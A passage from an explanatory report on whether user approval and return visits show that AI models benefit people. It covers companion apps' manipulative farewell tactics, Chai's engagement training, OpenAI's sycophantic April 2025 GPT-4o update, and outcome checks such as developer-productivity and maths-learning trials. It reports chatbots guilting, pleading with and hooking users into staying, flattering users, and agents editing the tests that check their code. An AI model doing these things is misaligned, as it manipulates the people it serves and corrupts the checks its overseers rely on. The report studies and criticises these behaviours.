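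The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Everyone had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which excluded people who valued their assistant more than that. By the end of the trial, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

Zhao and colleagues also checked on participants two weeks after they could use AI freely again. The group that had stopped for two weeks reported using AI less than the group that had stopped for one day. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. The two-week group was still less lonely, perhaps because some had kept up the habit of asking other people. They may have had good reasons to go back to ChatGPT, since most used it to get things done. But a company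 could not have told from their return that two weeks without ChatGPT had made them less lonely.

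## How companion apps hold users, and what users gain

Most people open ChatGPT to get something done, and any attachment they form is a side effect. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell the attachment itself. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which grow when users stay longer and keep coming back. A feature that makes users fonder of the chatbot brings in revenue whether or not it does them any good. If emotional pull can bring users back without benefiting them, the effect should be easiest to see in these apps.

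### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with the wellness app Flourish. The share was higher in longer conversations and sometimes exceeded half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the chatbot a last chance to persuade them to stay.

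To see how apps use that chance, the researchers tested six popular ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used any of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or refusing to let the user go.

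Five of the six apps did this, in 37.4% of cases on average, and the sixth, Flourish, never did. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai.

Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no paid extras, which fits the idea that apps try to keep users from leaving in order to make money. But six apps are too few to test that idea, and the other five don't clearly fit it. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no advertising and a rate more than twice as high. Some of the behaviour may also come from users. Character.AI hosts millions of characters created by its users, and a jealous vampire may refuse to let people leave because its author wrote it that way. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

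They then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to test whether the tactics work. Each person talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app. The exchange ended with one of the same five replies or a neutral one, and participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

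| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the six-app test | Messages sent after the farewell | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleading, as in "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Demanding an answer first | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Curiosity hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
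| Coercion, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |

All five tactics kept people talking, but the curiosity hook worked best by far. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a kind goodbye.

The researchers asked people how they had felt when the reply arrived, and attributed the hook's effect to curiosity. With the other tactics, anger led people to send extra messages but not to stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

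A further experiment with 1,160 people confirmed the result for the hook. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while the enjoyment people expected from continuing stayed at about 57. It seems to make people want to continue more without making them like it more. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

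The message counts overstate the tactics' power, because many of the extra messages were second attempts to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people said again that they were going, and 43% answered politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". The participants were also paid to take part and hadn't chosen when to say goodbye. Losing a minute and a half to curiosity does little harm once, but it could add up for someone who uses the app every night.

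### Which tactics a retention check would catch

A company that judged these replies by whether users came back would probably drop the crude ones. Coercion raised the intention to quit by 28 points, and pleading raised it by 24. The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, did not differ significantly from the neutral goodbye on this measure, so it would pass a retention check. Surprise that the user is leaving so soon, the most common tactic in the apps, would pass too. These two tactics made up about half of the manipulative replies.

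People rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they had not simply failed to notice the manipulation. In the experiments on flattery, users seemed to lose trust when they noticed the assistant flattering them, which gave some hope that they would also return less. But the results for the hook suggest that people can notice mild manipulation and not mind it enough to leave.

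These figures measure only intentions, which people formed after reading a single exchange with a fictional app. The comparison may also favour the hook, because the neutral reply in this experiment, "Okay. That's all for now", was curter than the kind goodbye Jessie had given and may have put some people off.

The hook might also lose its effect over time. Someone who stays to hear "one more thing" five nights in a row and hears nothing worthwhile may start to ignore it, as Facebook's users eventually tired of clickbait. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps have very long sessions but lose many of their users in the long run. We'd expect this if tricks for prolonging a visit stopped working, but people could also leave because the novelty fades or they have found someone to talk to.

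The table suggests that companies had not optimized these farewells very hard. The curiosity hook produced more than twice as many extra messages as any other tactic, yet it made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies. A company that had run many tests and kept whatever prolonged conversations would probably use the hook much more.

### Training for engagement at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is Chai's unusually direct account of training a companion on users' behaviour, though the technology it describes is now several generations old. The researchers used a small open model called GPT-J. They preferred a version trained further on novels, because the one trained on ordinary dialogue gave bland replies.

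They then trained a second model to predict how engaging each reply would be. Paying annotators to judge replies would have been slow, so they used what Chai's users did after each reply, drawing on 50 million partial conversations. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four answers, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score.

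To measure retention, Chai split new users into groups, normally of at least 10,000, and gave each group a chatbot with or without this scoring. It then recorded how many users came back on various days up to the thirtieth. The table shows the improvement in retention over the chatbot without scoring.

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
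| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain means 13 were.

As the first two rows show, training on whether people kept talking lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference in retention between these two rows is less certain than the gains themselves. The paper is also a rough draft, with an X in place of some of its other figures.

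Keeping a reply instead of asking for another is a kind of approval, so the second row describes training on approval. This training raised the rate at which users returned by about a quarter. Irvine and colleagues can't tell whether the replies became more useful or only more appealing, because they didn't measure whether users were better off. They collected no data on loneliness, mood or sleep, or on whether people wanted to use the app less.

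They did this because they wanted the chatbot to be entertaining. Return visits are a fairly good measure of that, since people who keep going back to a story are probably enjoying it. But Chai also offered characters who act as friends and mentors. A friend who is always fun to talk to may still be bad for someone, and none of the paper's measurements would show it.

The label for continued conversation also creates a problem at the end of a chat. When a user says good night and the chatbot says it back, the conversation normally ends, so the chatbot's reply counts as a failure. If the chatbot instead says it has a secret to share and the user asks what it is, that reply counts as a success. A model trained this way could learn to use curiosity hooks even if no one at the company had thought of them.

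It is unclear whether Chai's chatbots learned this. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them, but it may have changed its training by then. Companion app companies have since published little about whether users return, so it is hard to know what they now train on or how long their users stay.

### Relief from loneliness

People who use companions often say they feel less lonely, and experiments partly support this. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, proposed that companions help mainly by making people feel heard, more than by being quick or well informed. In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

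*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, reports that talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness in studies, both after a single session and over a week. It relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using an assistant designed for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

In another, longer experiment in the review, people who texted a randomly chosen human peer every day became less lonely than people who texted an AI companion. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had briefly met in person first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

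These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A nurse who gets home at four in the morning may have a choice between a companion and YouTube, and the companion is probably better for her. A student who talks to a companion instead of visiting a friend down the hall may be losing out. If both open the app every day, their return rates are identical, even though only the nurse benefits.

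Flattery can also make people feel heard, as the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues showed. A companion that makes people feel heard may relieve their loneliness for an evening without leaving them less lonely a month later. The small trial of Replika, for instance, detected no change in loneliness.

The trial of Flourish by Cachia and colleagues had a better result, though the app's effect on loneliness was very small. Students without the app also became less lonely over the semester, as they settled in.

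Flourish shows that a companion app can be popular without pleading with users. It never pressed departing users to stay, and students still used it more than the researchers had asked them to.

Users' accounts deserve some weight, and so do their monthly payments, according to the argument from revealed preference. But people who know how a conversation feels may still misjudge what a year of such conversations does. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research in which users said that companions gave them emotional validation and a chance to practise social situations. A separate analysis in that research found that companion users also expressed more of several kinds of distress.

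### What grief for a lost companion shows

In early 2023, the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app, which gave researchers an unplanned test of how much a companion matters to its users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Many reacted to the change as if someone had died or become a stranger. The app still worked and the companion kept its name, but it no longer behaved like the partner they knew.

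Other changes have had similar effects. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarizes an analysis that used Reddit posts to study 30 disruptions across companion platforms. Anxiety, stress, grief and talk of suicide rose immediately after the disruptions. People who post on Reddit about a companion are probably more attached than most users, so the analysis can't show how common such reactions are, but the loss is clearly serious for some people.

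A user's grief at losing a companion shows that the companion mattered to them. It doesn't prove that they were dependent on it, just as we don't usually tell a widow that her grief proves she was dependent on her husband. But it also doesn't show that the companion did them much good, since people suffer when they give up cigarettes too.

Suppose two people are equally upset on the day Replika changes. One started using it after his wife died, and it helped him sleep and get out of the house again. The other had gradually stopped answering her friends' messages because her companion was easier company. They would get the same score on a questionnaire about grief that day.

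We could begin to tell them apart by waiting. If he is still sleeping badly six months later, he has probably lost something that was good for him. If she is seeing her friends again and feels better than before the change, the companion was probably holding her back. Researchers would also need to follow similar users whose companions had not changed, because either person's life might have improved or worsened anyway. An immediate rise in distress on Reddit can't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't show how users fared later.

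People were reluctant to leave Facebook and sad to part from Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots, although neither Facebook nor the chatbots had improved their well-being. Distress at losing a product is therefore a poor measure of its benefit. Neither case involved people who had spent years with one companion, for whom the loss could be much worse.

The distress also depends partly on how the company makes the change. In the analysis of 30 disruptions, several reactions were worse when users had less support during the transition. A user who gets a month's notice and a chance to say goodbye may cope with a change that would devastate them if it happened overnight.

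Users' grief over a changed companion creates a problem for a company that relies on retention to judge its product. Suppose its companion has become too possessive, and the company releases a version that encourages people to see their friends. Attached users will be upset, and some will leave. Retention will fall, complaints will rise, and the new version will look worse on every measure the company normally watches.

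Adding the possessiveness would have caused no such alarm, because users don't grieve for a companion they aren't yet attached to. A company that follows its return rate may therefore find it easy to make a companion more possessive but very hard to undo the change.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to restrict some of these designs, mostly for children. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed companion-chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. A second California law will replace that rule with stricter ones, most of which start in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). It sets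 default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours per day, turns off notifications, and requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against suggesting that a child needs to return often (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. A year later it was also investigating AI companies over risks more generally (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two state laws that start in January 2027, in Washington and Oregon, target companions that feign distress or try to arouse guilt when a minor wants to leave (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026; Oregon Legislative Assembly, *Senate Bill 1546*, 2026). Those clauses cover pleading but perhaps not the curiosity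 hook, which involves neither distress nor guilt. Washington's broader ban on manipulative engagement techniques might apply to it.

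## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which did well on approval and on return

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. According to several employees, this version had stood out in a live test for both user approval and daily return.

### How OpenAI built and chose the update

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model update. The April update combined fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had some reason to trust this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding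 sycophancy in check.

Approval data already played a large part in training GPT-4o. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) republished a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how this worked. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model to give the kind of answer they picked. Staff called the method local user preference optimization, or LUPO. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

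For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI decided to release the version that users liked despite the doubts of a few staff. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday.

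Over the weekend, users filled social media with examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune). One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries call GG. The restoration took about a day.

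### What OpenAI has confirmed, and what rests on its employees

OpenAI has confirmed that the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. The "usage patterns" it examines in A/B tests could mean daily return, minutes of use or messages sent, and OpenAI doesn't say which of these went up. The claim that daily return rose comes only from the employees who spoke to the Times.

The employees' account is plausible, because four people gave it and the company was by then using daily and weekly return to judge updates. But nobody has published the size of the rise, the number of users in the test or the length of the test. The employees' description would fit an increase from 50% to either 50.3% or 55%.

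In explaining the failure, OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. If the employees are right, OpenAI already had data on whether users came back, and those data favoured the sycophantic version, so the missing signal would have been something else.

The two accounts also differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. These accounts can both be true, since testers often notice problems they weren't asked to look for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

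### How much of the rise flattery could explain

Because an A/B test assigns users at random, a clear difference in return between HH and the older version would show that HH caused the difference, but not that flattery did. Fresher data and better memory may have made HH more useful, and people also return to assistants they find useful.

In terms of the earlier model (benefit b, empty appeal f, and g for how strongly empty appeal brings people back), two quite different updates can produce the same test result:

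| Possible explanation | Change in b | Change in f | g | Change in approval | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH is more useful, and flattery brings nobody back | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| HH is less useful, and flattery brings people back | −0.2 | +1.0 | 0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

If the first row is right, return correctly indicated an improvement, and HH's flattery was annoying but incidental. If the second is right, return failed as a check. The public evidence is consistent with either explanation.

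Memory can add to both b and f. An assistant that remembers Ruth's accounts can warn her that she can't afford the second shop, but it can also praise her in more personal terms. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A cleaner experiment would compare two versions trained identically except for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, much as Meta varied only the weight on hearts. OpenAI may already have run something like this, since it says each change looked beneficial individually, but it hasn't published the results.

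HH presumably competed with GG, the version then in use. Soon after HH's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the test probably compared a very flattering assistant with a fairly flattering one, and it can't show how a franker assistant would have done. HH was also the best of a handful of candidates, so luck probably exaggerated its lead.

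GPT-4o's earlier history gives a stronger hint that approval training raises return. People who had worked on prerelease versions trained heavily on user preferences said these versions showed little improvement on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. But the approach greatly increased daily active users. One of these people described the increase to the Journal as "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small, statistically significant one.

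Science and reasoning tests cover only part of what makes an assistant useful, so these results don't show that people liked the model without benefiting from it. A model that explained tax forms more clearly would win comparisons and bring people back without scoring higher on physics. Daily active users also include newcomers, so their number can rise even if existing users return no more often. The person quoted was describing the general approach, not HH.

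### Would a longer test have caught it?

OpenAI at first blamed short-term feedback, suggesting that the test had been too short. The Verge Today quotes the company admitting that it hadn't properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this view, people who enjoy the praise at first may be annoyed by it within a month, and a company that waited would see them leave.

Some evidence from other products supports this. Facebook's users took much longer than a month to respond to clickbait, and the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost much of their lead in engagingness over the month. But those chatbots stayed ahead, and the agreeing chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested was still appealing after three weeks of conversations.

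GG gives a rough idea of what happens over a longer period. It had been in use for about a month when OpenAI brought it back, and it then remained the default. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and 800 million by November, so flattery hadn't driven people away in large numbers. This is weak evidence about return, though, because new users can offset departures in the total, and the less flattering GPT-5 took over in August.

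A longer test would have been least likely to reveal the most serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people in such crises came back daily and stayed for many hours, so they would have counted as satisfied users in any retention figure. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far AI causes these crises, as opposed to accompanying them. One of the first warnings was a batch of enthusiastic emails that Altman received in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

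OpenAI would also have struggled to fit in a long test. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. GG came out in late March and HH in late April, so a test comparing them could have lasted four weeks at most. To learn how people behave after three months, the company would have had to delay HH until July or keep some users on GG after everyone else had moved to HH.

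Expert judgement and public complaints exposed the fault, rather than falling use. OpenAI was monitoring early usage and feedback that weekend, but it hasn't reported any drop in use. Two days would have been too short to detect a drop in weekly return, so the episode doesn't prove that use would have stayed steady.

The complaints also don't prove that most users disliked HH. They came from the most vocal users, who could spot the flattery more easily than people in the A/B test. Each person in the test saw their own conversations and had no reason to compare them with anyone else's, while on social media one person's ridiculous example could alert thousands of others to look for the same thing. Sharing examples works well against flattery as crude as praise for soggy cereal, but GG had been flattering people for a month without forcing a rollback.

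OpenAI sensibly decided to give its own staff's judgement more weight. It promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early and comment on it directly.

### Daily users after the rollback

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

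Many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. At a public Q&A, an admirer of GPT-4o told him that the strong bonds people had formed with it should count as "a measure of success".

By October the company was worried about growth. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the 5% goal for daily active users. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be a friend again. The company now lets customers choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

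This looks like the problem a companion company would face if it tried to make its product less possessive. A version that was better for vulnerable people seemed worse by the measure that management watched. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its willingness to validate people, and Google released a popular image generator soon after GPT-5 came out. Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that ChatGPT later reached a record 910 million weekly users, short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. Growth therefore continued, though the change in manner may have slowed it.

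A target for daily users also gives a company little reason to notice the people most at risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, but the company could easily mistake the loss of all of them for ordinary fluctuation.

In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. In his memo he asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He also said that ChatGPT should be at the top of LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from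 the higher engagement it brought.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Those precautions may work. But as with Meta's choice of hearts, if a company trains on approval in order to raise daily use, daily use becomes a much weaker independent check.

### What companies said when advertising arrived

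On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults who use ChatGPT free or on its $8-a-month plan. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Without ads, a free user's return visit was mainly a cost, in computing power, but now it is also a chance to show an ad.

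OpenAI said that ads would not influence answers and that it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also promised not to optimize for time spent, but it could keep that promise and still target daily users. For example, if an update raised the number of people who open ChatGPT on a given day from 50 to 60 of every 100 users, but cut their time from 20 minutes each to 10, total time would fall from 1,000 minutes to 600 while daily users rose by a fifth. Whether people were better off would depend on why the extra ten came.

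OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that daily and weekly active users keep reaching record highs, and describes a cycle in which better models bring wider adoption and adoption brings revenue. Growing businesses often publish such figures, and these don't show whether OpenAI still compares candidate models by how many users return, as its employees say it did in 2025.

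Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the ads test began. In a New York Times essay, republished as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig expected the first ads to follow the company's rules but feared that later ones wouldn't, because OpenAI would have a financial incentive to break them. Hitzig also wrote that OpenAI reportedly already optimized for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. The essay attributes this to earlier reports, so it adds no independent evidence about how OpenAI trains its models, even though Hitzig worked there. Hitzig's proposals included giving independent experts and users' representatives binding power over how the company uses conversations for advertising.

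Anthropic made the opposite decision on ads, partly because they would reward the company for longer and more frequent visits. In its February 2026 statement, it also warned that such incentives tend to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions instead. This weakens the incentive to increase visits but doesn't remove it, since a subscriber who stops coming back will probably cancel. Anthropic doesn't say in the statement whether it considers users' return when it chooses between versions of Claude.

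Anthropic's constitution, published a month earlier, is more specific about behaviour. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people, or encourage excessive use or reliance, when this isn't in their genuine interest. If someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about them having other support. Anthropic uses the document in training but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

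The constitution also expresses the hope that people will leave their conversations "feeling better off". Measuring that feeling would have the same weakness as measuring approval, because people can feel better off when they aren't. This may have happened to some users of Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeing chatbot.

Statements like these describe what companies intend, and investigators have started asking for records of what they do. In June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about how it maintains engagement and encourages people to keep using ChatGPT. The subpoena also covers sycophancy, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight other states sued the company in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states treat some models' sycophancy and imitation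 of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and make users dependent. The states have yet to prove this. The A/B results for HH would be directly relevant to their claim, especially if OpenAI also kept separate results for the version trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

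## Task success, verified correctness and other outcomes as checks

Approval and return both depend partly on what users believe about an assistant, so an assistant can raise both by giving users false beliefs. A downstream outcome, meaning a result outside or after the conversation, may not have this weakness. For example, if someone asks for a program that sorts invoices, the assistant's praise for the idea doesn't affect whether the program sorts them.

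### Four tests for an outcome measure

An outcome used as a check should, above all, not depend on how the user feels. An exam mark doesn't go up because the pupil enjoyed revising, but a course rating might.

A company should also ask whether the assistant can influence the measurement. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, can sometimes edit the tests that check its code.

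A later measurement gives consequences more time to appear. But OpenAI was updating GPT-4o too often to wait a year to learn how each version had turned out.

Outcome checks cover only some conversations, because many produce nothing to test. If a company checks its assistant's code with tests and everything else with user approval, the code may improve while the assistant keeps flattering users about their business plans.

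The table applies these tests to six outcomes. The answers are rough judgements.

| Outcome | Depends on the user's feelings? | Can the assistant influence the measurement? | Delay | Conversations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes automatic tests | No | Yes, if it can see or edit the tests | Minutes | Coding tasks that have tests |
| A project accepts ("merges") the code and keeps it | Slightly, through the reviewer | Somewhat, by writing code that is hard to review | Days to months | Shared software projects |
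| Facts match a reliable source | No | A little, by keeping its claims vague | Minutes to days | Factual questions |
| Exam results without the AI | Hardly | Hardly | Weeks to months | Study and training |
| The user's later regret | Yes, but the user knows the result | Yes, if it shapes how the user explains the result | Days to years | Decisions with a visible result |
| Well-being after some weeks | Yes | Somewhat, by changing what users compare their lives with | Weeks to months | Any, but one conversation rarely has much effect |

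The outcomes that flattery affects least apply to a narrow range of conversations, while those that could apply to conversations about a quarrel or a bad month rely on the user's own report.

In the earlier model, g measured how strongly empty appeal brings people back. Empty appeal has almost no effect on exam marks, so a company that compared versions P and Q by exam marks would choose P however heavily Q flattered, although an exam measures only one part of benefit.

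### Developers who felt faster

Even experts doing checkable work can misjudge what an assistant does for them. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks in large public software projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip usually decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The researchers estimated the change in working time, adjusting for how hard each task had looked in advance:

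S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two times directly. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

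After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They liked the tool and returned to it even though it had slowed them down, and this happened without flattery. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers stayed only because they misjudged their speed. Some developers said that work took less effort with AI, and a tool that makes a tiring job easier may be worth using even if the work takes longer.

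With so few developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also reported their own working times, and they knew their projects so well that AI could help them less.

The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error included zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

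AI companies would have the same difficulty if they tried to compare users with and without an assistant, because the more people want to keep a product, the harder it is to recruit them for a trial that might take it away. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and others in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

By mid-2026, the main question was how much AI speeds developers up. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been.

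Counts of finished work also suggest a large gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that a researcher's total output there has more than doubled, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The research group Epoch AI studied merged code in OpenAI's Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models.

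The amount of merged code is better evidence that an assistant helps than a user's feeling of working faster, but the assistant can inflate that amount by writing longer programs. It would have more trouble inflating the amount of code that a project still uses a year later.

### Exams without the assistant

Correct answers can also be a misleading check if the assistant supplies them and the user wanted to learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

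Some pupils practised with a chatbot like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. They then took a test on their own. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to pupils who had practised without AI:

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
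| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutoring chatbot | +127% | About the same |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

A company that judged these chatbots by practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both helped pupils learn, even though the scores were based on verified answers, which flattery can't change. Tracking whether pupils came back might not have corrected the mistake, since a pupil who has learned less has more reason to ask for help with the next set of problems.

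Testing what users can do without the assistant isn't always appropriate. A tourist who asks for a menu translation usually doesn't want to learn Turkish. The right outcome to measure depends on what the user wanted, and the company may have to ask them.

### What people do with advice

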